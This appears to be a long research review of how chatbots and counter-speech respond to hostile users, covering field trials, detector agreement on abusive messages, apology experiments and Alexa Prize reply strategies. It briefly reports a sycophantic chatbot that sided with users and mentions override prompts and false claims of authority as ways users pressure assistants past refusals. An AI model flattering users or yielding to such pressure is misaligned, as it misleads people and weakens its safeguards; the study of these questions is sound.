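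The endorsement was part of the message, so in principle a chatbot could also cite somebody the user respects. In the coding case it is hard to think who that would be, because few programmers look to an authority on whether it is acceptable to call an assistant useless.

Prominent speakers can also reach people before they post anything hateful. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), Jahani, Kolic and colleagues studied 73,136 Nigerian users of X (formerly Twitter) who had engaged with ethnic hate, and made about half of them eligible to see short videos by Nigerian celebrities. Hate posts fell by 2.5% across that half, and by an estimated 5.5% among those who received a video. No group saw the same message from an unknown person, so the trial cannot show how much the fame contributed. The users also posted 4.6% less overall, so they may have become less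 active rather than less hateful.

### Readers and reputation

If counter-speech works through bystanders, it should change how they respond to the hateful post. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, tested this in Poland on tweets hostile to Ukrainian refugees. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write replies as a Polish Twitter user with humanitarian values, checked each reply by hand and posted 753 of them. Another 729 hostile tweets received no reply. For each tweet, the researchers divided the new likes by the new views over the following days.

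Among tweets that started a discussion and gained at least ten views, this rate was 23% lower when the AI had replied (p = 0.027). Among those with at least 100 new views, it was only 8% lower, and the difference was not significant. The effect therefore seems to come largely from tweets that few people saw, where one or two likes change the rate a good deal. The rate did not change significantly for hostile tweets that were themselves replies. Podolak and colleagues suggest that readers are less likely to notice an answer deep in a thread.

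At most, this shows that AI-written counter-speech can make readers less willing to endorse a hateful tweet. The researchers did not measure whether the people who wrote the tweets became less hostile, so the result does not conflict with trials in which AI-written replies failed to calm anyone. An ordinary private chat has no other readers who could like an abusive message, so the result matters for a chatbot only where other people can read the exchange, such as when an assistant answers in a group channel at work.

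Damage to a user's reputation also depends on other people seeing the posts. A typical warning in this research tells the user that hateful posts can damage their "personal and professional reputation". Like other stock replies that assume an audience, this would normally be untrue in a private chat, unless an employer or school reads the logs. The provider may be able to suspend the account or close the conversation, but neither penalty affects what other people think of the user. Losing the reputational risk could matter a good deal, because only a warning about consequences reduced hateful posts in the largest trial of AI-written counter-speech discussed here.

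### AI-written replies from accounts that looked human

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran that trial on X in June and July 2024. They analysed 2,664 users who had posted hateful content. They randomly assigned each user to receive no reply, a generic message prepared by the researchers, or a message tailored to the post by Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Both kinds of message came in two versions, one asking for empathy with the people under attack and the other warning about the consequences of posting hate. The researchers then followed the users for two weeks.

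| | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts over two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI-tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| AI-tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

These are unadjusted averages. Bär and colleagues also adjusted for each user's earlier behaviour and for account features such as age. After adjustment, people who received the generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than people who received nothing (p = 0.022). AI-tailored empathy made users 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the hateful post (p = 0.03), the opposite of what the researchers had hoped. Compared with the generic versions, tailored warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts (p = 0.032), and tailored empathy led to a larger rise in toxicity (p = 0.048).

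The paper's title is more alarming than these numbers justify. The study ran 18 main tests, covering four kinds of reply, three outcomes and a second round of comparisons between tailored and generic messages. Four tests reached the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. None would remain significant after a standard correction for running so many tests. The extra hateful posts after tailored warnings also stopped being significant when the researchers allowed the effects to differ for paying subscribers. The fairest conclusion is that the tailored AI replies showed no benefit and may have done some harm.

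The trial also reversed the 2021 finding by Hangartner and colleagues that empathy had a small effect and warnings had none, even though its generic messages drew on that work. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile since then. Because the two studies conflict, designers should not rely much on either ranking.

The accounts in the trial looked human. People ran them under ordinary unisex names and posted about sunsets between replies, and nothing told users that a model had written the text. The trial therefore tested how users respond to AI-written replies from an apparent peer, not from a chatbot. It also cannot separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of tailoring, because no human wrote tailored replies and no model wrote generic ones.

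Tailoring is the more awkward of these for a chatbot, since a reply to the coding user has to be about that user's program. Other evidence suggests that tailoring can help or hurt, depending on the method. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments with an older Llama model. Some simple methods, which gave the model the preceding messages and some of the user's past comments, produced replies that human raters found more fitting and persuasive than generic ones. Several other methods made the replies worse. The raters were crowdworkers who had not written the toxic comments, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether an angry person would calm down.

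### When users know that a machine is speaking

Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised the tailored replies as the work of a language model and felt deceived or resisted the advice, which would matter a great deal for chatbots. This is plausible, as other studies have found that people can often tell AI-written counter-speech from the human kind, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not ask the users what they thought. Even if it is right, chatbot users are in a different position, because they know from the start that they are talking to a machine and so cannot feel deceived about that.

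Experiments suggest that disclosing an AI from the outset often makes little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers asked 2,800 people to discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that treated their side as reasonable. Some saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the conversation, some saw stronger warnings about flattery, and some saw no label. The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they intended to make amends. Participants without a label may have assumed they were talking to an AI anyway, which would make the plain banner a weak test of disclosure.

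PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports a similar result for political messages. In a survey experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, labelling a message as AI-generated did not stop it from persuading readers. But neither experiment involved people who were attacking anyone. Someone who reads a policy argument may judge it on its content and hardly think about the source, whereas a user who has just called an assistant useless has already expressed an opinion of the source.

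The trial closest to a private chat with a hostile person is Foote, Kumar and colleagues' *Taming toxic talk* (2026). The researchers worked with seven large Reddit communities to run an experiment with 893 users who had recently posted toxic content, inviting people to talk with AI chatbots about it. Over the following month, they found no significant change in toxic behaviour compared with a control group. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes chatbots can reform hostile people, but less so for a designer who only wants the user's next message to the assistant to be more civil. The researchers measured later behaviour on Reddit, and an assistant's reply could make that next message more civil without changing how the user treats other people.

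*Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence on what sounds wrong coming from a machine. The participants were 52 young adults in China, all bystanders who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet. They read hateful posts on a simulated discussion site, each followed by a reply from Civilbot, an openly labelled bot. Every participant saw eight kinds of reply, which differed in tone, in whether they asked a question, and in whether they appealed to reason or feelings.

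Participants rated the replies that appealed to reason clearly higher than the emotional ones, which several found hollow. One said of the bot's declarations of solidarity, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words", but added that the same statement from a real person would be believable. Others disliked hearing the bot say "I", or felt uneasy when its tone was hostile because a machine was attacking a human. Participants found the bot moderately credible, at 3.3 out of 5, but rated the strength of its reasons at only 2.8.

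These are the views of onlookers, and no group saw the same replies from a person, so Wang and colleagues cannot show that the label made the replies seem cold. A person who posted a stock phrase about standing with nurses might sound hollow too. Still, the complaint fits the coding case. If the assistant wrote that the word "useless" had hurt it, the user would have good reason to doubt it, and the reply might remind the user that a chatbot wrote it, which is why it is unconvincing.

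None of these experiments gave hostile users the same reply under a human label and an AI label, which would isolate the effect of the speaker. The case for expecting a chatbot to do worse than a person therefore rests on theories of how counter-speech works and on Munger's small groups.

### Why a machine might do better

A chatbot's objection may also be easier to accept than a person's. An objection from another person can feel like an attempt to win, particularly if that person belongs to a rival group, and giving way means losing face. Munger's replies backfired when they came from a Black account with few followers and went to men who had shown their name or photo. These men may have felt challenged by someone they looked down on. A chatbot doesn't belong to a rival group, and a user who takes back an insult in a private chat does so with no one watching. The lack of an audience removes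 two of the four mechanisms, but it also removes a reason to keep fighting.

Some participants in Wang and colleagues' study thought that hateful posters would be unlikely to confront a bot directly. One said, "People usually won't argue with a robot." Participants also pointed out that a bot does not get tired or upset, so it can give its hundredth reply in the same tone as its first. That would be an advantage if calm replies help for only one message at a time, as the German Twitter data suggest.

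However, those participants were guessing about other people, and in the coding case the user has already started arguing with a robot. Silence would also be weak evidence of persuasion, since people may decline to argue with a machine because it has persuaded them or because they don't think its opinion is worth an answer.

A machine's opinion can still matter to people. The chatbot that took people's side in their disputes influenced them even under a banner identifying it as non-human, so its approval seems to have mattered to them. In laboratory studies, conversations with language models have also weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the change lasted. Those conversations involved no peers or onlookers, so the four mechanisms cannot be the only ways a reply works. A machine can also give reasons and information, or be pleasant to talk to.

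But these successes are a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot objects to abuse. People in a dispute generally like to hear that they are right, and the chatbot told them so. A chatbot that objects to abuse is telling users that they have behaved badly, and they may dismiss a machine's disapproval much more easily than they accept its praise. The lack of rivalry could also make the objection less effective, because a speaker who cannot humiliate users may be unable to shame them.

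Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on the reply's purpose. A rebuke like "You shouldn't use language like this" relies on the user caring what the speaker thinks, so it could lose the most force when the speaker is a machine. If the user wants a program that runs, it hardly matters who wrote a correct diagnosis of the crash, and some users may find it easier to accept one from a machine than from a colleague who would remember the argument.

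## Identifying the hostility, and whether an apology calms it

Correctly diagnosing a crash helps a user whose program has crashed, but not one who insults the chatbot for fun, demands sexual attention from it or tries to override its instructions. A designer therefore has to know what kind of hostility a message contains before choosing a reply.

### What the user may be doing

The coding user is frustrated with a failed answer. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) records a shorter example of this frustration. A user wanted a train that arrived by 9:45, and the system offered one that left at 10:45. The user asked how that train could arrive by 9:45, the system said it did not understand, and the user wrote "you are useless". The insult came with a fair report of an error, so the reply should address the error.

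Experiments also suggest that errors trigger the hostility. In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (2023), Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues gave 175 people a chatbot that worked and 201 people one that made a series of errors. They saw no increase in frustration or aggression with the working chatbot. With the faulty one, frustration drove aggression, especially among impulsive people.

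Most frustrated users never become abusive. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. Some misunderstanding, wrong output or other difficulty occurred in 49.7% of them, but users were rude to the AI in only 0.9%. Even if every rude conversation also contained a difficulty, users would have been rude in fewer than 2% of the conversations with a difficulty. The true share could be somewhat higher, because a language model gave each conversation a single politeness rating and may have overlooked one insult in a long chat. In another 81.5% of conversations, users were blunt, writing terse commands without softening them, so a designer who treated bluntness as abuse would misjudge most users.

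Other people abuse chatbots for amusement, or to show that they are in charge. "Shut up or I'll delete you" is a typical threat. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, studied conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that had won the 2005 Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation. About 10% of the word stems in these conversations were abusive. Users also tested what the chatbot could do and repeatedly raised the question of who was human and who was a machine.

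*Verbal abuse in human-chatterbot conversations* explains abuse in terms of power. The user is the master and the chatbot the slave, and abuse may be a way for users to set themselves apart from the machine. De Angeli told Times Higher Education that fun could not explain all of the abuse, because some users seemed to see machines as a threat that had to be "put in their place". If that is right, a grovelling reply would give these users what they want. A short, even-tempered reply gives them less to react to, and the chatbot has no error to correct.

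Some of this hostility has little to do with chatbots. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* compared 40 Twitter users who had written to one of two well-known robots, some abusively and some not. Those who abused the robots were also abusive more often in their other tweets. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that for some users, the wording of the reply neither causes the abuse nor can stop it.

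Sexual harassment, such as a user repeatedly telling a coding assistant to be their girlfriend after it has declined, needs a different reply again. Hard-core sex came up in about 11% of De Angeli and Brahnam's sample. *What's to bullying a bot?* (Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck, 2021) examined 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and found more sexual comments and more verbal aggression when it appeared more humanlike. This is a correlation, but it gives designers a reason to keep flirtation and coyness out of the reply. The assistant should state the limit plainly and return to its task.

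An assistant shouldn't necessarily sound as mechanical as possible. *Anger Against the Algorithm?* (Bellger, Brendel and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment with 210 people in which users who perceived an AI as more humanlike were less angry and frustrated after it made an error. The 2023 experiments found effects in both directions. A humanlike manner may calm people whose task failed but encourage those who came to harass.

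A user applying coercive pressure might falsely claim to be a police officer. Shao and colleagues found a group of users who met refusals with urgency, emotional stakes, social pressure or claims of authority. These users want the assistant to change its decision, so the reply has to stay consistent with it. Neither sympathy nor an objection to their tone addresses the pressure. Some demands are harder to classify. "Just answer the question" might be an attempt to get past a safeguard or a reasonable complaint about a long-winded reply.

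When a user asks for hateful content, such as a racist story, the chatbot only has to decide whether to write it, so a reply about how the user should speak to it would be irrelevant.

### Two detectors that barely agree

Zeng and colleagues tried to measure user hostility in 777,453 English conversations between the public and 25 language models, with about 1.5 million user messages in total. The conversations took place from April to August 2023 on a demonstration site for the model Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Many visitors go there to probe the models, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. The models are also very old now.

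The researchers used two detectors. One was a lexicon of word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and override prompts. The other used the harassment and hate labels from an OpenAI moderation classifier. The lexicon flagged 31,755 messages and the classifier 16,484, but only 3,240 were in both groups.

A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, compares how often two detectors agree with how often they would agree by chance. These two agree on 97.2% of messages, which sounds impressive until one notices that both leave almost every message unflagged. Two detectors that flagged messages at random, at the same rates, would agree on 96.8%. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

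$$\kappa = \frac{0.9721 - 0.9683}{1 - 0.9683} \approx 0.12$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The detectors disagree because they look for different things. The classifier usually misses override prompts, which need not contain a toxic word, but it flags many requests for toxic content. A language model reviewed 223 messages that only the classifier had flagged and labeled just 8.1% of them as aimed at the assistant.

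The lexicon also raised many false alarms, such as swearing in fiction and roleplay, so Zeng and colleagues multiplied the number of flagged messages in each group by the share that the reviewing model judged genuine. The following calculation reproduces their estimate, but not its margin of error.

| Flagged by | Messages | Judged genuine | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
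| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Mistreatment in a broad sense, which includes override prompts and pressure for sexual content, makes up 0.90% of all user messages. Insults are much rarer. The insult patterns matched 0.086% of messages, and the reviewing model classified 30% of the matches it checked as genuine, which works out to roughly one message in 4,000.

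The estimate could also be too low. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that were typical, the true rate would be many times higher than 0.90%. But the 29 came from a small part of the data, and all four cases involved roleplay or requests for content, not insults. The rate is similar to the 0.9% on Claude.ai only by coincidence, because that figure counts whole conversations in which the user was rude.

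The disagreement is more useful to a designer than the rate. An off-the-shelf moderation filter would miss many override prompts. It would also flag many requests for offensive jokes, and those users would get the reply the designer had written for insults.

### Whom each model attracts, and when hostility starts

Users were far more hostile to some models than to others. The classifier flagged harassment in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1 and in 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a rate more than 13 times as high. Something in fastchat-t5-3b's replies may have provoked people.

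Zeng and colleagues tested this by separating each user's first message from the messages that followed a reply. The rate for first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, a 36-fold spread, while the rate for later messages ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%, a less than sevenfold spread. Many first messages were copies of the same prompt, but removing the duplicates still left a 15-fold spread. A model cannot provoke a message sent before its first reply, so most of the difference must come from who uses each model and what they want to try on it.

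The comparison relies on the moderation classifier, which mostly flags toxic material that users request rather than abuse of the model. A weak or unrestricted model may have attracted more people looking for racist jokes. The dataset also doesn't separate sessions in which users chose the model from blind comparisons in which they could not. A company therefore can't conclude that its assistant is replying badly just because its logs contain more hostility than a competitor's.

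The kind of hostility also changed over the course of a conversation. The lexicon flagged coercion in 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second messages, and the rate rose only to 0.74% by the twelfth. Insults, threats and profanity started at 0.84%, dipped at the second message and then climbed to 1.25% by the twelfth. This rise was steeper among conversations that lasted at least twelve user messages, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, so it can't be explained by hostile users staying longer.

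This is probably because people prepare override prompts in advance, while frustration builds up during the chat. The figures for insults and threats are rough, though, because they are raw matches and most of them are swear words. Only 11.5% of the profanity matches that the reviewing model checked were abusive, and some of the rise could come from roleplay that gets cruder as it goes on. Still, the timing suggests that when an insult arrives in the tenth message, the assistant should first check whether its last few answers were wrong.

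### What follows an apology

Zeng and colleagues tested whether apologies precede calmer messages by examining 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The assistant apologised in 59,300 of them. The lexicon flagged the user's next message as hostile after 3.16% of the replies with an apology and 1.66% of the others.

Researchers usually compare such rates as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio of the two odds is

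$$\frac{0.0316 / 0.9684}{0.0166 / 0.9834} = \frac{0.0326}{0.0169} \approx 1.93$$

which agrees, allowing for rounding, with the 1.94 that Zeng and colleagues report. In absolute terms the difference is about 15 extra hostile messages for every thousand apologies. Nearly 97% of apologies were followed by no detected hostility, and because apologies were uncommon, about 85% of the hostile messages came after replies without one.

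The researchers then adjusted for other features of the conversation.

| Adjusted for | Odds ratio for an apology |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.94 |
| Whether the reply was a refusal | 1.58 |
| Also hedging, length of the reply, and position and length of the conversation | 1.56 |
| Also whether the user's previous message was hostile | 1.25 |

Refusals account for most of the first drop. Models often write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so an apology is partly a sign that the user's request was refused. The last adjustment accounts for users who were already hostile. An insult can prompt both an apology and another insult, and a message was far more likely to be hostile if the user's previous one had been. This adjustment removes about half of the remaining association, measured on the log-odds scale. An odds ratio of 1.25 is modest but still clearly above 1.

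"Hostility" in this result again covers more than insults. Insults and threats make up only about 5% of the lexicon's flags across all user messages. The rest are mainly swearing, demands, override prompts and sexual requests, so many of the "hostile" messages after an apology may be second attempts to get something the model had refused. One of the lexicon's patterns also matches users who tell the assistant to stop apologising, which creates a small association by definition. That pattern can't explain all of the association, because Zeng and colleagues found a slightly stronger one when they dropped the pattern's category and two other unreliable ones. They also found the association when they used the moderation classifier instead of the lexicon.

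### Why apologetic models received less hostility

Across 24 models, those that apologised more tended to receive less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. This is the opposite of the relationship within conversations, but both can be true, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose one model apologises in 12% of its replies, and users are hostile after 1% of its apologies and 0.5% of its other replies. A weaker model apologises in only 4% of its replies, and users are hostile after 4% of its apologies and 2% of its other replies. With both models, hostility is twice as common after an apology. Yet overall, users are hostile after 0.56% of the first model's replies and 2.08% of the second's. The model that apologises more has calmer users because it is better in other ways.

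Zeng and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the apologetic models more carefully, so they attracted calmer users and frustrated them less. The apologetic models do not seem to have started with calmer users, because a model's apology rate had almost no correlation with hostility in users' first messages (0.05). It is more plausible that they gave fewer frustrating answers, though with only 24 models it is hard to be confident. Nothing in the data suggests that making an assistant apologise more often would reduce abuse, though a developer who saw only the comparison between models might expect it to.

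### Whether the apology is to blame

An apology often follows a failure, and the failure may be what angers the user. Suppose a fix fails and the coding user politely replies, "it still crashes". The assistant apologises and offers a second fix, which also fails, and the user calls the assistant useless. In the data, an apology precedes an insult, but failures caused both. Adjusting for earlier hostility does not correct for this, because the first complaint was polite. The researchers also could not adjust for the failures, because they had no measure of whether the answers were correct.

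Other results point to unhelpful replies as the problem. Refusals were followed by hostility at least as reliably as apologies were (1.97 against 1.56 after the same adjustments), and longer replies were followed by less hostility. Zeng and colleagues had 60 apologetic replies checked. Of these, 53 contained a real apology, and 56.6% of those 53 came with a refusal or no real answer. A designer most needs to know whether apologies with a real answer were also followed by more hostility, but 60 replies are too few to show this. Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim and call for an experiment.

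*You are an Idiot!* (Brendel, Greve and colleagues, 2020), an earlier experiment, comes close to testing this. It asked 169 people to book a tyre change through a chatbot that made deliberate mistakes. The chatbot first offered an appointment at 11 p.m. on a Sunday more than a year away. It then asked the user for a date, rejected it, and finally offered a sensible one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One was plainly helpful ("Please provide a different appointment date and time"), one kept apologising ("I am terribly sorry for the inconvenience"), and one blamed the user.

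| Chatbot's manner | Users | Used abusive language | Frustration (1–8) | Satisfaction (1–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 54 | 0% | 3.81 | 4.52 |
| Apologising | 59 | 17% | 3.72 | 4.83 |
| Blaming | 56 | 38% | 4.15 | 3.17 |

Frustration did not differ significantly between the groups, and people were about as satisfied with the apologetic chatbot as with the helpful one. However, more people said something abusive to the apologetic chatbot. The apologies seem to have made it easier to be rude without making people feel worse. This fits De Angeli's account of dominance, in which a submissive partner invites abuse.

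The result needs some caution because a single researcher identified the "abusive language", which included sarcasm, irony and deliberate capitals as well as insults, and because no participant needed a real appointment. The apologetic chatbot also criticised itself, with lines such as "Sadly, I still make many mistakes", so the experiment tested a submissive manner as a whole, not just the word "sorry". Random assignment still rules out the main alternative explanation of the Arena data, because all three chatbots made the same mistakes and eventually booked the appointment.

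### What other apology experiments add

Most recent experiments measure preference or trust instead of abuse. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people a fictional user who catches a chatbot in a mistake, then asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry", the explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and the empathic one focused on the trouble the error might have caused. The same correction followed each apology.

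People generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the empathic version when the chatbot had made a sexist assumption about Alice's career, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. The participants were calm onlookers, and every version contained an apology and a successful fix, so the study cannot show that an apology is better than a correction alone. But if the coding assistant apologises, it should probably use the apology to explain what went wrong ("the second fix missed an empty input").

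*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), a review, reports research in which explanations helped people recover their understanding after a failure, expressions of regret helped them recover emotionally, and the two together worked best. It also describes a study in which an AI's apology could do better than a human's when people blamed the failure on technical or outside causes, and worse when they saw it as an internal or human error. A coding mistake could count as either, so the study gives the coding assistant little guidance.

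Expressing empathy is riskier. *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (University of South Florida, 2026) reports three experiments on service failures in which a chatbot's empathy could worsen customers' reactions, although empathy from a human employee can calm people down. Empathy from a chatbot may feel intrusive and undermine trust. This can be reconciled with the evidence from online threads that acknowledging a grievance helps, if what matters is whether the chatbot confirms a fact or claims a feeling. A chatbot that says "You're right, both fixes failed" is confirming the user's complaint, but one that says "I feel your frustration" is asking the user to believe something about the chatbot itself.

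Research on companies shows that the effect of an apology also depends on whether the customer has noticed the problem. Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle (2026), in *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps*, found that apologising to customers who were unaware of a failure could reduce satisfaction, trust and repeat business. CMM's *Are Apologies for a Service Failure Always the Best Policy?* (2026) describes five experiments with the same result and explains that an apology tells people something went wrong. The coding user already knows this, so a first apology should be safe in this respect. But an assistant that apologises by habit keeps suggesting failures that the user may not have seen.

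*Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment, which covered 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had arrived late. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to receive nothing, a $5 coupon, an emailed apology, or both, then tracked their spending for 84 days. The coupon was generally effective and earned Uber more than it cost.

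An apology alone could backfire. In VoxEU's *Why do we apologise?*, the researchers report that customers who received an apology and then had more bad rides ended up thinking less of Uber than if it had not apologised. The worst results came from emails in which Uber explicitly promised to do better. These raised spending at first but had lowered it by the end of the 84 days, even among customers who also received a coupon. Halperin and colleagues' 2018 draft adds that repeated apologies were especially likely to be worse than sending nothing.

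How much customers spend after a company emails an apology is very different from whether users insult a chatbot, but the explanation carries over well. On this account, an apology is a kind of promise, and people who accept it hold the company to a higher standard afterwards. The coding assistant would break that promise if it apologised for missing an empty input and then, within a minute, missed the same input in the next version of its code.

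### Apologising once, with the correction

There is little evidence against making one brief apology with a specific account of the error and a working correction. People like explanations, the user already knows about the failure, and the correction removes the grievance. Repeated apologies without a correction are harder to justify. They resemble the manner that drew more abuse in the tyre experiment, they break an implied promise each time, and they take up a reply that could have contained a fix. None of these experiments compared the two approaches with angry users of a current assistant, and a trial that did so would have to be large because hostile messages are rare.

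*Chatbot apologies* (2025) contrasts rote apologies with full ones, which acknowledge the facts and accept responsibility. It argues that a chatbot's apologies are usually wordier than rote ones but do no better. Users sometimes notice, as when one asked the train-booking system why it was apologising and it replied that it was "programmed to apologize even when i dont have any reason to do so".

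The case is harder when the assistant can't find the fix. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted AI agents just after an error in a task and checked whether they corrected it. Without help, the best of 12 models fully recovered only 16% of the time. In one set of tasks, telling agents that they had made an error, or where it was, barely changed the number of corrections. Describing the error and how to repair it raised that number from 10 to 70 in 228 attempts. Most of the agents were given another model's mistakes, so they may do better with their own.

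"You keep making the same mistake" is about as informative as the bare notice in that experiment. After a second failure, the coding assistant would do better to ask for the error message or the input that caused the crash than to apologise again. Users can often help. In the Claude.ai conversations, 76.8% of the difficulties in which the user corrected a factual error by the AI ended productively. Those users may have had easier problems, but a question at least gives the coding user a way to help. If the assistant has run out of ideas, it can say so and list what it has already ruled out.

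## Choosing the first reply to an abusive message

When a user reports a crash and insults the assistant, the assistant can resolve the complaint by sending the right fix, but it still has to decide whether to respond to the insult. The most direct evidence on what to say comes from people who abused a chatbot without researchers asking them to. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) compared eight kinds of reply to offensive remarks and recorded what the users did next.

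The researchers entered their chatbot in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon let university teams test conversational bots on its customers. When a customer said "let's chat" to an Alexa device, Amazon connected them to one of the competing bots at random. Between late May and late August 2020, the researchers collected 13,276 conversations in which the user said something offensive. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, possibly because Alexa has a female voice by default.

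The experiment predates current assistants. Its bot answered abuse with scripted lines, and its users had come for small talk rather than a working program. The closest later trial with hostile users is the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues, but their chatbots talked to people about comments aimed at someone else. The researchers did not vary how the chatbots responded when users abused them.

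### Eight replies and three measures

When the Alexa bot detected an offensive remark, it chose one kind of reply and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. It could avoid the subject ("I'd rather not talk about that"), ask why ("Why did you say that?"), object ("That is a very suggestive thing to say") or express what Li and colleagues call empathy ("If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't"). Some replies added the user's name, and some ended in a redirect, such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" The researchers say only that the exact wording within each kind was chosen at random, but the similar group sizes suggest that the kind was too.

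The main outcome is the re-offence ratio, the share of conversations in which the user was offensive again after the bot replied to the first offence. For users who re-offended, the researchers also counted the turns until the next offence. For the others, they counted the turns until the conversation ended, which shows whether the user kept talking or left.

| Reply | Conversations | Re-offence ratio | Turns until next offence | Turns until the end, if no further offence |
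|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking why | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Asking why, with name | 836 | 94.7% | 1.33 | 2.41 |
| Avoidance, with name | 867 | 93.8% | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Avoidance | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Objection and redirect | 1,859 | 47.1% | 6.83 | 12.3 |
| Avoidance and redirect | 1,759 | 46.6% | 7.32 | 13.5 |
| Empathy and redirect | 1,814 | 43.2% | 6.72 | 13.1 |
| Avoidance and redirect, with name | 860 | 40.6% | 8.6 | 16.3 |

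The paper gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points for the 46.6% and calls it a confidence interval, but it matches one standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.466 \times 0.534}{1759}} \approx 0.012$$

The usual 95% interval would be about twice as wide, or 2.3 points either way. This matters only for the small gaps in the table.

### What the redirect adds

Adding a redirect to avoidance cut the re-offence ratio from 91.8% to 46.6%. The style of the reply mattered far less. Among the three replies with a redirect but no name, the ratio ranged from 43.2% with empathy to 47.1% with an objection. The ratio was about 3.5 points lower with empathy than with avoidance, a difference that was statistically significant by the usual standard but not after correcting for the number of comparisons.

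Li and colleagues never tested an objection or an empathetic reply without a redirect. Either alone might have done better than avoidance, or just as badly. So the data show only that objecting makes little difference when the bot also changes the subject.

A redirect also brings up a new topic and ends in a question, so the user has something else to answer. A user who hears only "I'd rather not talk about that" has to think of the next subject, and the offensive one is already on their mind. But a question alone is not enough. Asking why had the worst ratio in the table, presumably because any honest answer returns to the offence. Some of that result may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted any remark that contained an offensive phrase as re-offending, even if the user repeated the phrase while explaining it.

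Foote and colleagues had a similar experience with their first chatbots, which opened by asking people why they had written a toxic comment. Of those conversations, 29% included hostility. The figure fell to 11% with later versions, which began with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the older or newer versions, and they changed the invitation and the chatbots' tone at the same time, so the opening question may not account for the whole drop. Still, both experiments suggest that a chatbot should not ask people to explain their abuse.

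Fewer users re-offended after avoidance with a redirect than after avoidance alone, and this wasn't because they hung up before they could. Users who did not re-offend after a redirect continued for 13.5 turns on average, whereas the few who did not re-offend after avoidance alone were gone about one turn later. Users who heard a redirect therefore had more chances to re-offend.

The lowest ratio, 40.6%, came from avoidance with the user's name and a redirect. Only users who had told the bot their name could get this reply, and people who introduce themselves may be more cooperative. Without a redirect, they re-offended as often as anyone else (93.8%), so this could explain the result only if they were also more willing to follow a change of subject, which is possible. An assistant that knows a user's name only from the account should be more careful with it, because using it after an insult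 could sound like a reprimand or a reminder that the company knows who they are.

### An earlier experiment that disagrees

The 45 points look less secure beside earlier data from the same chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team built the bot and reports re-offence ratios for the same eight replies. Li, Soylu and Manning were also on that team.

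| Reply | Earlier experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why, with name | 63.8% | 94.7% |
| Avoidance, with name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoidance | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Objection and redirect | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Avoidance and redirect | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Empathy and redirect | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Avoidance and redirect, with name | 34.6% | 40.6% |

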